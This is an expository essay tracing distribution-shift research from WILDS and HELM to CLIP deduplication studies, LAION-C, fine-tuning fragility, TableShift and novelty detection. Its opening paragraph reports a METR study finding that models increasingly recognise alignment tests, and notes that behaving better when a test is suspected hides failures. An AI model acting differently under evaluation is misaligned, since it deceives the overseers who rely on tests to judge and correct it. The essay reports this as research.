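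Unlike an image classifier, a language model may also treat a test differently from real use. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a November 2026 research note from METR, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used investigator agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. If a model behaves better when it notices these signs, the difference between test and use becomes a distribution shift that hides failures, and an investigator that writes unrealistic prompts will miss them.

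## Percy Liang's group: from the WILDS benchmark to evaluating language models

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R measure how well a classifier handles images altered by effects such as fog or rendered in forms such as embroidery. Percy Liang's group at Stanford was more interested in how a tumour detector trained on some hospitals' slides performs at another hospital. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts like this, working with specialists who already had to deal with them.

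### Ten shifts met in practice

Each WILDS dataset combines data from different sources, called domains, such as hospitals, cameras or reviewers. Some datasets test a model on domains that were not in its training data. Others use the same domains in training and testing, but score the model on the group where it performs worst. The last two columns of the table give an ordinarily trained model's score without and with the shift. The measures differ between datasets, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

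| Dataset | Task | Shift | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photograph | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumours in tissue | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment of cells | New batch of experiments | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict what a molecule does | New molecular structures | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Find wheat heads in a field | New countries | 63.3 | 49.6 |
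| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Worst-served demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | Classify land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellites | New countries | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | New reviewers, worst-served tenth | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Complete a line of code | New code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

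Camelyon17 contains about 456,000 small image patches from lymph node slides of breast cancer patients at five hospitals. Researchers train a model on data from three hospitals, tune it on a fourth, and test it on the fifth. Laboratories stain tissue differently, so a shade of pink that is normal in one hospital may be unusual in another. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A fall from 93.2% to 70.3% therefore removes more than half of the model's advantage over guessing.

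Part of such a drop could occur because the new slides are harder, a concern that also applied to ImageNetV2. Wheat, for example, grows more densely in some countries, which makes the heads harder for any model to tell apart. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included the test domains and compared the two models on the same test images, so that the remaining gap came from the first model's unfamiliarity with those domains. They did this for the wheat images but not for Camelyon17, so part of its 22.9-point drop could be due to harder slides.

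Koh and colleagues kept only datasets with large drops in performance, so WILDS is not evidence that shifts in practice usually do this much damage. They left out a driving dataset because new weather and places made little difference to object recognition. They also rejected records of New York police stops, on which models were less accurate for some racial groups and places. Training specifically on those groups did not help, so distribution shift was not the cause.

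### What the specialised algorithms achieved

Koh and colleagues tried three algorithms that use the domain labels during training. CORAL penalises a network if its internal features have different averages or correlations in different domains. IRM looks for features on which the same final classifier works best in every domain. Group DRO, which Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Liang had developed for neural networks, trains for the worst domain instead of the average:

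$$\min_\theta\;\max_{d}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_d}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the error of a model with weights $\theta$ on an example $x$ with label $y$, and $P_d$ is the data from domain $d$.

On the new hospital, ordinary training scored 70.3%, Group DRO 68.4%, IRM 64.2% and CORAL 59.5%. On the cell images, IRM reduced accuracy from 29.9% to 8.2%. Scores clearly improved only on the toxic comments, where Group DRO raised them from 56.0% to 70.0%. CORAL and IRM also helped there, but only because the researchers' versions of these methods showed the model more examples from small groups.

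Koh and colleagues acknowledged that these tests were partly unfair. CORAL was designed for cases where unlabelled data from the new domain is available, and hospitals do accumulate slides that nobody has labelled. A year later, in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets and ran more than 600 experiments.

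The methods they tried included FixMatch, Noisy Student and SwAV. FixMatch has a model predict labels for the unlabelled images from the start of training and trains it on those predictions. Noisy Student finishes training one model, then uses its predictions to train another. SwAV first trains a model to group similar images using only the unlabelled ones, then trains it on the labelled ones.

| Training method | Tumours, new hospital (%) | Land use, worst region (%) | Wildlife, new cameras (F1 score) |
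|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8 | 33.7 | 30.6 |
| Ordinary, with data augmentation | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| Ordinary, with the missing labels supplied | – | 58.7 | 44.0 |

The tumour and land-use images were the only clear successes, and no method convincingly beat ordinary training on the other six datasets. SwAV's 91.4% on Camelyon17 also makes it unlikely that the fifth hospital's slides are much harder than the others, which had been a doubt about that dataset. Random colour changes during training account for about half of the improvement, probably because they imitate differences in staining, and nobody had an equally good way to alter a molecule or a product review.

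The bottom row suggests that labels were the main thing missing. Photographs from thousands of extra cameras improved wildlife recognition only when the animals in them were labeled. Sagawa and colleagues also checked their versions of the methods by training on photographs and testing on sketches, where all but CORAL beat ordinary training. Success on sketches was therefore a poor predictor of success on these eight datasets, which supports the group's case for building WILDS.

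### What the group expected of pretraining

Before the extension appeared, several of the people who worked on it had written about foundation models as a different remedy. In August 2021 Stanford's new Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the report that introduced the term "foundation model". Sang Michael Xie, Ananya Kumar, Rohan Taori, Tony Lee, Sagawa, Koh and Hashimoto wrote its section on distribution shift. Four of the seven had helped build WILDS, Kumar and Hashimoto worked on the extension, and Taori had led the Berkeley study of 204 image classifiers.

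Liang's group called foundation models "a particularly promising approach to robustness". In their example, developers who want to estimate poverty in Malawi, where there are few surveys, could pretrain a model on unlabelled satellite images of the whole world and then fine-tune it on survey results from Nigeria. They argued that most robustness methods deal with one narrow type of shift, whereas pretraining had helped with damaged images, new regions in satellite images and new topics in text. Their main example was CLIP, which beat a ResNet-50 with the same standard accuracy by 6 points on ImageNetV2 and 35 points on ImageNet Sketch.

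They expected pretraining to leave two problems at least partly unsolved. One was spurious correlation, such as treating grass as a sign of a cow. A broad dataset may include enough cows on beaches to remove that association, but it can also introduce other false ones, including prejudices about groups of people. The other was extrapolation far beyond the training data, especially over time, since the data cannot cover events after training ends. Besides CLIP's weakness on satellite images, they noted that ImageNet pretraining barely helped large models with medical scans.

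The WILDS extension gave the group reason to be cautious about pretraining. Many of its models started from weights pretrained on ImageNet or on general text, and they still did badly under shift. But ImageNet is far smaller than CLIP's training set, so this was a weak test of web-scale pretraining. Sagawa and colleagues suggested combining broad data with unlabelled data from the task itself.

The 2021 section is the best evidence of why the group changed direction, because members of the group wrote it during the change. The technical reason they gave was that pretraining worked on more kinds of shift than the alternatives. They still wanted research on robustness, but focused on how to pretrain and adapt foundation models. For example, they noted that fine-tuning a whole network can distort the features it learned in pretraining, the problem Wortsman and colleagues were addressing by averaging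 weights.

### Robustness as one column in a grid

Liang, who directed CRFM, next led a project to test language models in general. Stanford HAI's *Language Models Are Changing AI*, which announced the project, gave transparency as the reason. Companies were releasing models without comparing them by a common standard, and rarely tested them for anything beyond accuracy.

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 scenarios, such as answering questions about a story or summarising news. They scored the models on accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They covered 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric, since some combinations make no sense. Before this, the average model had been tested on 17.9% of the scenarios, and some well-known models had no scenarios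 in common. The paid models cost $38,001 to use, and the open ones took about 19,500 GPU-hours to run.

For robustness, a program rewrites each question in ways that should not change the answer, for instance by adding common misspellings or changing capital letters. The model gets credit only for its worst result across the versions:

$$\text{robustness}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{t\in T}\;\text{score}\big(f(t(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

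where $f$ is the model, $T$ is the set of rewritings, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are a question and its correct answer. Suppose a test has four questions in three versions each. A model answers every version of two questions correctly, but misses one version of each of the others. It has answered 10 of 12 versions correctly, or 83%, yet its robustness is only 50%.

For two of the scenarios, Liang and colleagues also used questions that people had edited to change the right answer. A model that still gives the old answer is probably relying on something irrelevant.

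The typing errors that HELM added with software are a synthetic shift, and WILDS had started from the argument that results on synthetic shifts are a poor guide to natural ones. Liang and colleagues explained that measuring robustness to distribution shift would have required test data sorted into domains and information about each model's training data, which companies often kept secret. They also explained that searching for the most damaging changes to a question would have taken too many queries. HELM did include one WILDS dataset, CivilComments, as its test of toxicity detection.

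Across the scenarios, robustness followed accuracy very closely. Liang and colleagues saw a parallel with *Accuracy on the Line*, but thought the result depended partly on how they measured robustness. A model that cannot answer a question in its original form is unlikely to answer every rewritten version, so some correlation is almost inevitable. HELM had no measure like effective robustness, which would have accounted for that correlation. Some models may still have been more robust than their accuracy would suggest. For example, BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, ranked much higher on robustness than on accuracy.

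A close correlation can also hide serious failures. A 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia was the third most accurate on questions about stories, scoring 72.6%, but its score fell to 38.9% on the rewritten versions. The form of the prompt also mattered, a problem image classifiers didn't have because they took no prompts. A single model's accuracy on the same scenario could range from 30% to 80% depending on how researchers presented the task.

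HELM also found a gap between dialects in naturally occurring language. Meta's OPT predicted tweets in African American English less well than tweets in White English, needing 2.114 bits to encode each byte rather than 1.506, about 40% more. Too little African American English in the training data is a plausible cause, but the tweets may also have been inherently harder to predict. Ruling that out would require a model trained on more African American English.

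### HELM after 2022

Robustness seems to have stopped being a regular part of HELM's scores when the benchmark was simplified. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) described the original as "quite heavyweight" and replaced it with a smaller set of tests that covers only capabilities. An older guide to the software, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, lists typing errors and dialect changes among the software's features. The later *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* names efficiency, bias and toxicity as measures beyond accuracy but does not mention robustness. The code for rewriting questions may still exist.

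The 2022 results were a good reason to drop the robustness score, since a score that closely follows accuracy adds little to a ranking. Ren and colleagues later made a similar argument about safety benchmarks. The case for dropping it is weaker for someone choosing a single model, who would want to know about a fall from 72.6% to 38.9%.

Other groups adapted HELM to particular fields. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* describes MedHELM, for which researchers from Stanford and Microsoft asked clinicians which tasks were worth testing. Koh and colleagues had similarly chosen the WILDS datasets with specialists. CRFM was still adding leaderboards in late 2025, including one that ranks models in Arabic. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained HELM since 1 June 2026, and its leaderboards will receive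 no new results.

### Taori and Alpaca

Rohan Taori moved from Berkeley to Stanford for a doctorate. In 2022 he and Hashimoto studied a distribution shift that models themselves cause, which happens when models train on data that earlier models produced. They found that biases grow less if a model's outputs have the same proportions as its training data.

In March 2023 Taori, Ishaan Gulrajani, Tianyi Zhang and others, including Liang and Hashimoto, released Alpaca, a small model that follows instructions. They started with 175 instructions written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more examples, for less than $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples for less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

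According to the announcement, the team built Alpaca because models like ChatGPT still made false statements and repeated stereotypes, and academics could not study these faults properly while the best models were closed. Alpaca had the same faults. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, when the capital is Dodoma. The team took down its public demonstration within days, citing the cost and the weakness of its content filters. The announcement does not give Taori's own reasons for leaving image robustness, and he does not appear to have given them elsewhere.

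Later work on similar models showed that Alpaca's near-tie with a much larger model was misleading. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley trained models to imitate ChatGPT. Human judges liked the outputs, but the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. On tasks rare in the imitation data, they hardly improved on their base models. Taori had criticised robustness methods for much the same weakness in 2020, because their gains did not carry over to new test sets.

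### Xie and the choice of training data

Sang Michael Xie's move is the easiest to trace. In the 2021 section he led, Xie asked when a foundation model should train on varied data and when on specialised data, and argued that an answer would help researchers design better training sets. His two best-known papers of 2023 both address that question using tools from distribution-shift research.

The first, with Shibani Santurkar, Tengyu Ma and Liang, introduced DSIR, a method for choosing documents that resemble a target such as Wikipedia. It describes each document by its words and pairs of words, written $z$, and gives it the weight

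$$w(z)=\frac{p_{\text{target}}(z)}{p_{\text{raw}}(z)}$$

If a document's pattern of words is four times as common in the target as in the raw collection, the document gets a weight of 4, which makes it four times as likely as usual to be selected. Statisticians had long used such weights to make training data resemble test data. Xie and colleagues used them to select pretraining data, and could choose 100 million documents in a few hours. When they adapted models to eight specialised fields, the data DSIR selected worked about as well as data from sources picked by experts.

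The second method, DoReMi, came from a project with researchers at Google and decides how much of each kind of text to use. It trains a small reference model on the original mixture, then trains a second small model with a version of Group DRO:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_{d}\alpha_d\,\big[\ell_d(\theta)-\ell_d(\text{ref})\big]$$

The weights $\alpha_d$ add up to 1, and $\ell_d$ is a model's error on text of type $d$. Suppose the second model's error is 2.5 on encyclopedia articles and 3.1 on web pages, while the reference model's errors are 2.0 and 3.0. The weight on encyclopedia articles goes up, even though their error is lower, because the second model has more room to improve on them (0.5, against 0.1 on web pages). The web pages are hard for both models. WILDS had made a similar distinction between wheat fields that are unfamiliar and ones that are hard for any model.

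DoReMi averages the weights over the training run and uses them to mix the data for a large model. On the Pile, a public collection of text, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.6 times fewer steps to match the accuracy of one trained on the original mixture, and finished 6.5 points higher. An algorithm that had failed to beat ordinary training on most of WILDS had become useful for choosing data. Success was now measured by average accuracy across tasks rather than accuracy in the worst domain.

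### Koh's later subjects

By 2023 Pang Wei Koh had joined the University of Washington, where he worked with Ludwig Schmidt's group on DataComp. He also began studying the accuracy of text written by language models. FActScore, a 2023 measure by Sewon Min, Kalpesh Krishna, Koh and others, splits a generated biography into single claims and calculates the share that a trusted source supports, which was 58% for ChatGPT.

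The next year Koh and colleagues gave language models a searchable store of 1.4 trillion tokens. Accuracy on factual questions kept rising as the store grew, and a small model with the store could beat a larger one without it. People can also add new facts to such a store without retraining the model, which is a practical answer to one problem the 2021 section had expected pretraining to leave unsolved. Koh does not appear to have explained the change of subject, so the connection may be a coincidence.

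### Liang and Marin

Liang's own recent work is on building models. The biography for his talk *Marin* (2026) calls him the creator of Marin, a platform for developing foundation models in public. Kilaru and Hall (2025) explain in *Stanford's Marin foundation model* that Marin's founders started it because companies usually release only the weights of models they call open. The founders want "open" to cover the whole scientific process, including the data and code. Anyone can join, and Marin records its experiments, including the mistakes, as public entries on GitHub.

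Its first model had 8 billion parameters and was trained partly on DCLM's filtered web text. A 32-billion-parameter model followed in 2025. In Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the team writes that one person kept the training going on most days, and presents the project as a test of how much a small team can do with open software and data.

HELM left out distribution shift partly because Liang and colleagues could not tell what was unfamiliar to a model whose training data was secret. Marin, though not a robustness project, removes that obstacle by making its models' training data public.

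## Researchers who kept working on distribution shift

Researchers in Tübingen and at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Oregon State University kept studying distribution shift after seeing the same CLIP results as everyone else in the field. This makes them a useful comparison group for Schmidt, Hendrycks and Steinhardt, who changed subject. Most of the researchers who stayed switched their experiments from ImageNet classifiers to models pretrained on web data, and asked whether these models can handle unfamiliar data or have just seen similar data in training.

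### Removing the test's lookalikes from CLIP's training data

LAION's public datasets let the Tübingen researchers test whether CLIP had simply trained on pictures like those in the tests, as Hendrycks and colleagues had suspected of the network trained on Instagram. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched 400 million LAION images for lookalikes of the pictures in the usual robustness tests, measuring likeness by the cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings. About 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly labelled up to 69% of the duplicated drawings, but only 35% of those with no close match.

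This correlation does not show that the lookalikes caused the success, since drawings that are common on the web may also be easy to classify. The researchers therefore removed the lookalikes and trained CLIP again. For each test drawing, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that, so that LAION had no closer match to any test drawing than ImageNet did. For instance, if the best ImageNet match for a drawing of a lighthouse had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION image whose similarity to that drawing was above 0.6.

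Deleting 8.3 million close lookalikes of the test images from about 200 million training images lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same standard accuracy, would score about 14%. The same procedure for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. The lookalikes therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

The procedure left many other drawings in the training set, because a sketch of a cat could stay if it was not too close to any test image. A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues set out to remove drawings and other renditions altogether (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They hand-labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 test images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest, setting them strictly enough that about 98%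 of the images accepted into a category belonged there. They found that at least 6.4% of the images left after the 2023 deletions were renditions.

The sorting produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. The researchers trained the same small CLIP model on different mixtures of equal size and removed misplaced images from the test sets.

| Training data (57 million images) | Natural test images (%) | Renditions (%) |
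|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expected it to persist with larger training sets. They concluded that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new kinds of images. The true loss may be slightly larger, since a 2% error rate could leave about a million misclassified images among the natural ones.

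The 2024 paper's measurements are compatible with those in the 2023 paper, although it is framed as a direct challenge to that paper and shares five of its authors. CLIP can recognise a drawing of a lighthouse without having seen a similar drawing, provided it has seen plenty of drawings. Kempf and colleagues' later experiments with sketches also suggest this. Natural images helped somewhat too, because models trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Whether "illusion" is a fair word depends on what the model is for. How CLIP learned to recognise drawings doesn't matter for sorting drawings from the web, but users should not expect the same accuracy on images that look like nothing on the web.

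### LAION-C and distortions that are rare on the web

ImageNet-C had a similar problem. Its noise, blur and JPEG damage are common on the web, so a high score no longer shows that a model can handle damage it has never seen. In *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues designed six stranger distortions to replace ImageNet-C's. Brendel, Geirhos and Zimmermann supervised the work. The benchmark has about 131,000 images in 16 broad classes, such as "bird" or "boat", with five levels of each distortion.

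| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Best model (%) | Best person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it as short, bent line segments | 58.2 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | Moves regions and colour channels sideways | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6 | 63.4 |
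| Geometric shapes | Covers it with up to 1,000 circles, stars and squares | 81.0 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | Covers it with patches of other photographs | 53.4 | 35.7 |

Random guessing gives about 6% accuracy. To check that the distorted images still contained enough information, the researchers fine-tuned one model on distorted images. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines.

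The human scores come from 19 students in a darkened laboratory, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to pick a class. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the best human average, 55.2%, combines scores from different people. Students averaged 47.0% overall. The best model, a large network called EVA, scored 67.5%, while a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%.

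Li and colleagues set out to build a test that would be hard for web-trained models, but the best of those models beat the best people on four of six distortions. The researchers called this reassuring, but suspected that the models succeed partly by using the background. Some models still name the object at the highest sticker level, where stickers cover more than 90% of it. People and models also made different mistakes. Their agreement stayed below about 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same images.

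The Tübingen researchers who kept working on distribution shift also studied other subjects. In 2023 Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Brendel published a study that found larger vision models were no easier to interpret. Geirhos and Thaddäus Wiedemer later studied what video-generating models can do without training for a particular task. By 2025 Geirhos and Zimmermann were at Google DeepMind. That year, in *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer, Bethge and Brendel applied an idea from robustness research to language models. They found that a language model's error on one body of text predicts its error on another, and that this relationship depends heavily on the pretraining data but little on the model's size or architecture. Taori, Miller and their colleagues had found something close to this for image classifiers.

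### Unfamiliar images and biased data

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry at MIT tried to explain why pretraining helps greatly with some shifts and hardly at all with others in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024). They compared 55 pretrained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 trained on ImageNet from scratch. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and had been trained on two billion image-text pairs. Some of the pretrained models had high effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, but none gained more than 1.8 points on ImageNetV2.

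They distinguished two ways a model can fail. One is poor extrapolation, where the input is unlike anything in the training data, such as a night photograph given to a model trained only on daylight ones. The other is bias in the training data, such as the link between cows and pasture. A model that relies on that link can fail on cows on beaches even if its training data included a few of them.

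Their theory covers a simple linear classifier. Training starts from weights $w_{\text{init}}$, which are random or come from pretraining, and ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \mathrm{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the starting weights that lies in directions where the training inputs never vary, and training does not change it.

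In an invented example, two numbers describe each photograph. The second measures darkness and is 0 in every training image. Suppose the best first weight for the training data is 2. A model that starts from pretrained weights $(1, 3)$ ends at $(2, 3)$, and one that starts from $(0, 0)$ ends at $(2, 0)$. They give identical answers on every daytime photograph, including those they get wrong because the training data is biased. On a night photograph with values $(0.5, -1)$, the pretrained model computes $1 - 3 = -2$ and the other computes 1, so they choose opposite labels. Pretraining can therefore change what the model does at night, for better or worse, but cannot correct a bias in the daytime data.

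Experiments on real networks mostly supported this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways. Two of them, tinting the test images and turning them upside down, required extrapolation. The other two, tinting the training images according to their class and changing how common each class was, introduced bias. Pretrained models had substantial effective robustness to the first two and almost none to the others. The researchers also divided ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R into pictures that could pass for ImageNet images and pictures that could not, and pretraining helped much more with the second group.

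Their most practical result concerns CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. Models trained to recognise blond hair tend to rely on gender and do badly on blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole dataset barely helped. The researchers then used software to change the hair colour in a few portraits and trained on both versions of each, so that hair was the only useful difference. Fine-tuning CLIP on just 64 of these images made it more robust than fine-tuning on the full dataset. All 64 showed women, but pretraining allowed the model to extrapolate to men, and the edited pictures removed the bias.

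The two remedies also combined well on satellite images. Starting from CLIP corrected one set of errors, and retraining the last layer on data balanced between regions corrected a mostly different set. Doing both corrected most of the errors in each set.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that larger models and more pretraining data cannot overcome dataset bias. Their theorem covers a linear classifier trained until it fits the data as well as possible, and their experiments fine-tuned whole networks on the biased data. A zero-shot model isn't fine-tuned on that data, though it may have learned other biases from the web. ImageNetV2 is also a doubtful example because, as the researchers acknowledge, its images may simply be harder. Still, their results are good evidence that fitting a pretrained model to a biased dataset usually teaches it the bias.

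### How fine-tuning can damage a pretrained model

After working on *Accuracy on the Line*, Aditi Raghunathan studied how fine-tuning makes pretrained models less robust. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways to adapt a model to a task, retraining the whole network and retraining only the last layer (linear probing). Across ten shifts, retraining the whole network gave higher average accuracy on the original distribution (85% against 83%) but lower average accuracy on shifted data (59% against 66%).

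Their explanation, like the MIT theorem, starts from the fact that training changes nothing in directions where the training inputs never vary. This preserves what a linear classifier learned earlier, but it can harm a deeper network, because the last layer adapts to the features that have changed and then no longer fits those that haven't.

In an invented example, a small model multiplies an input's two numbers by feature weights of 1 and 1, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by a last-layer weight $v$, which starts at 1. The right answer is always twice the sum of the two numbers, but the second number is 0 in every training example.

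- Linear probing raises $v$ to 2, and the model is then right for every input.
- Retraining everything raises $v$ and the first feature weight together until both are about 1.41, since $1.41 \times 1.41 \approx 2$. The training examples now come out right, but the second feature weight is still 1, so the model multiplies the second number by 1.41 instead of 2.

The remedy is to do linear probing first, then retrain the whole network. With $v$ already at 2, retraining has nothing left to correct. In the experiments, this sequence was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 1 point on standard tests and 10 points under shift. Like weight averaging, which Schmidt's group had proposed a few months earlier, it preserves robustness that came from pretraining.

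At Carnegie Mellon, Raghunathan went on to study pretraining data and language models. Work with Sachin Goyal and others in 2024 showed that the best way to filter a dataset depends on how long the model will train, because good examples lose value with repetition. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a case where more pretraining data did harm. They used OLMo-1B, an open language model whose developers had released copies from different stages of training. The model improved throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several tests of reasoning and knowledge that the fine-tuning had not covered.

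The released copies also differed in their learning rates, so Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models to rule out learning rate as the cause. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, it did more damage the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning with fixed settings showed the same pattern. Long pretraining seems to make a model better but more fragile, and at some point the fragility outweighs the improvement.

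They call this "catastrophic overtraining", though the loss was only 2% or 3%. It also did not appear in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Either larger models avoid the problem or it starts later for them, and these experiments do not show which.

### Tables of records, where scraping is harder

Banks, hospitals and governments often make predictions from tables of data about people. Much of this data is private, so nobody can collect it from the web as LAION's makers collected pictures. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 tabular prediction tasks in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Ludwig Schmidt worked on it in the same year as DataComp, so even he had not left distribution shift completely.

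Accuracy fell by very different amounts in the 15 tasks. These are some of the results for the best of the standard methods:

| Prediction | What differs in the test | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Will a pupil answer the next question correctly? | School | −34.5 |
| Will a borrower repay a home-equity loan? | Estimated credit risk | −22.6 |
| Will a diabetic patient return to hospital within 30 days? | Source of admission | −5.9 |
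| Does a person have diabetes? | Race | −4.5 |
| Does a worker earn at least $56,000? | Region | −1.3 |

The researchers kept only tasks with a clear change in accuracy, so the table does not show how much damage such shifts usually do.

They tested 19 methods, including Group DRO and others designed for robustness. None consistently beat ordinary decision-tree methods such as XGBoost. Some robustness methods narrowed the gap between accuracy on standard and shifted data, but mainly by lowering standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues had warned in 2020 that the gap could be narrowed this way. As with images, models with higher standard accuracy tended to be more accurate on shifted data.

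The size of the accuracy gap depended largely on how much the proportions of labels changed between training and test data, with a correlation of about 0.7. For example, if most borrowers in the training data repaid their loans and most in the test data did not, a model would predict too many repayments. Methods designed for this kind of change did not close the gap and often made accuracy worse on both tests.

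Gardner and colleagues did not test any model pretrained on the web, so their results do not show that web data fails to help with tables. A year later Gardner, Juan Perdomo and Schmidt trained a language model on four million public tables. Given up to 32 examples of a new task, it was 5 to 15 points more accurate than XGBoost trained on the same number. This is progress where examples are scarce, but a hospital or bank often has thousands of its own records. The comparison also did not measure robustness to the shifts in TableShift.

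### Dietterich after ImageNet-C

Thomas Dietterich, who built ImageNet-C with Hendrycks, continued his long-running work at Oregon State on detecting inputs that a model was not prepared for. *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (2022), by a student of Dietterich and Alan Fern, is about images of classes missing from the training data. That year Dietterich and Alex Guyer also proposed the "familiarity hypothesis", that networks detect a new kind of object by the absence of familiar features, because they have no features for what is new about it. Such a detector could miss an unfamiliar object that appears beside a familiar one.

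Another student's dissertation, *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024), applied the work outside the laboratory, looking for blocked rain gauges in an African weather network. A gauge clogged with dust reports zero rainfall, which is also the most common correct reading, so the reading alone cannot reveal the fault. Comparing it with readings from nearby stations usually does, but existing methods performed poorly when a dust storm might have blocked several neighbouring gauges at once. Two of the new methods, which check readings across the whole network, did better. The dissertation also includes a test built from wildlife photographs, in which a system has to notice that something is new, identify the kind of novelty, and respond suitably.

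Dietterich has also criticised language models, in a 2023 talk called *What's wrong with LLMs and what we should be building instead*. In the slides for a later version, *What's Wrong with Large Language Models* (2024), he argues that a language model is a statistical model of a body of knowledge and not the knowledge itself. In his example, a small database lists three executives who work in California and one who works in Oregon. When queried about an unlisted executive, who actually works in Rhode Island, the database returns "unknown", while a statistical model predicts "California" with 75% confidence.

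Dietterich proposed keeping facts in a separate store that people can inspect and update, and using the language model mainly to understand and produce language. Some of the weaknesses on the slides, such as poor planning, come from tests of models now several years old. But the example shows the problem Dietterich had been studying all along, a system that treats an unfamiliar case as a familiar one.

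### Whether larger models will absorb the problem

The researchers who stayed can reasonably argue that distribution shift persists in a different form after web-scale pretraining. CLIP recognises drawings largely because it trained on drawings, fine-tuning can teach a model a dataset's biases or degrade what it learned in pretraining, and some data will never be on the web. The obvious reply is Hendrycks's "rising tide" argument that a large enough model will have trained on almost everything and will handle the rest.

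LAION-C is the best evidence for that reply. It uses distortions that web-trained models were unlikely to have seen, and the best models still beat people. Size seems to help, since a small CLIP model pretrained on LAION scored 36.4% and a much larger one scored 57.3%. An EVA model smaller than the larger CLIP model scored 66.8%, which suggests that its training method, predicting hidden parts of images, mattered too. But only the distortions were new, because the photographs came from ImageNet's validation set and the CLIP models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the objects were familiar.

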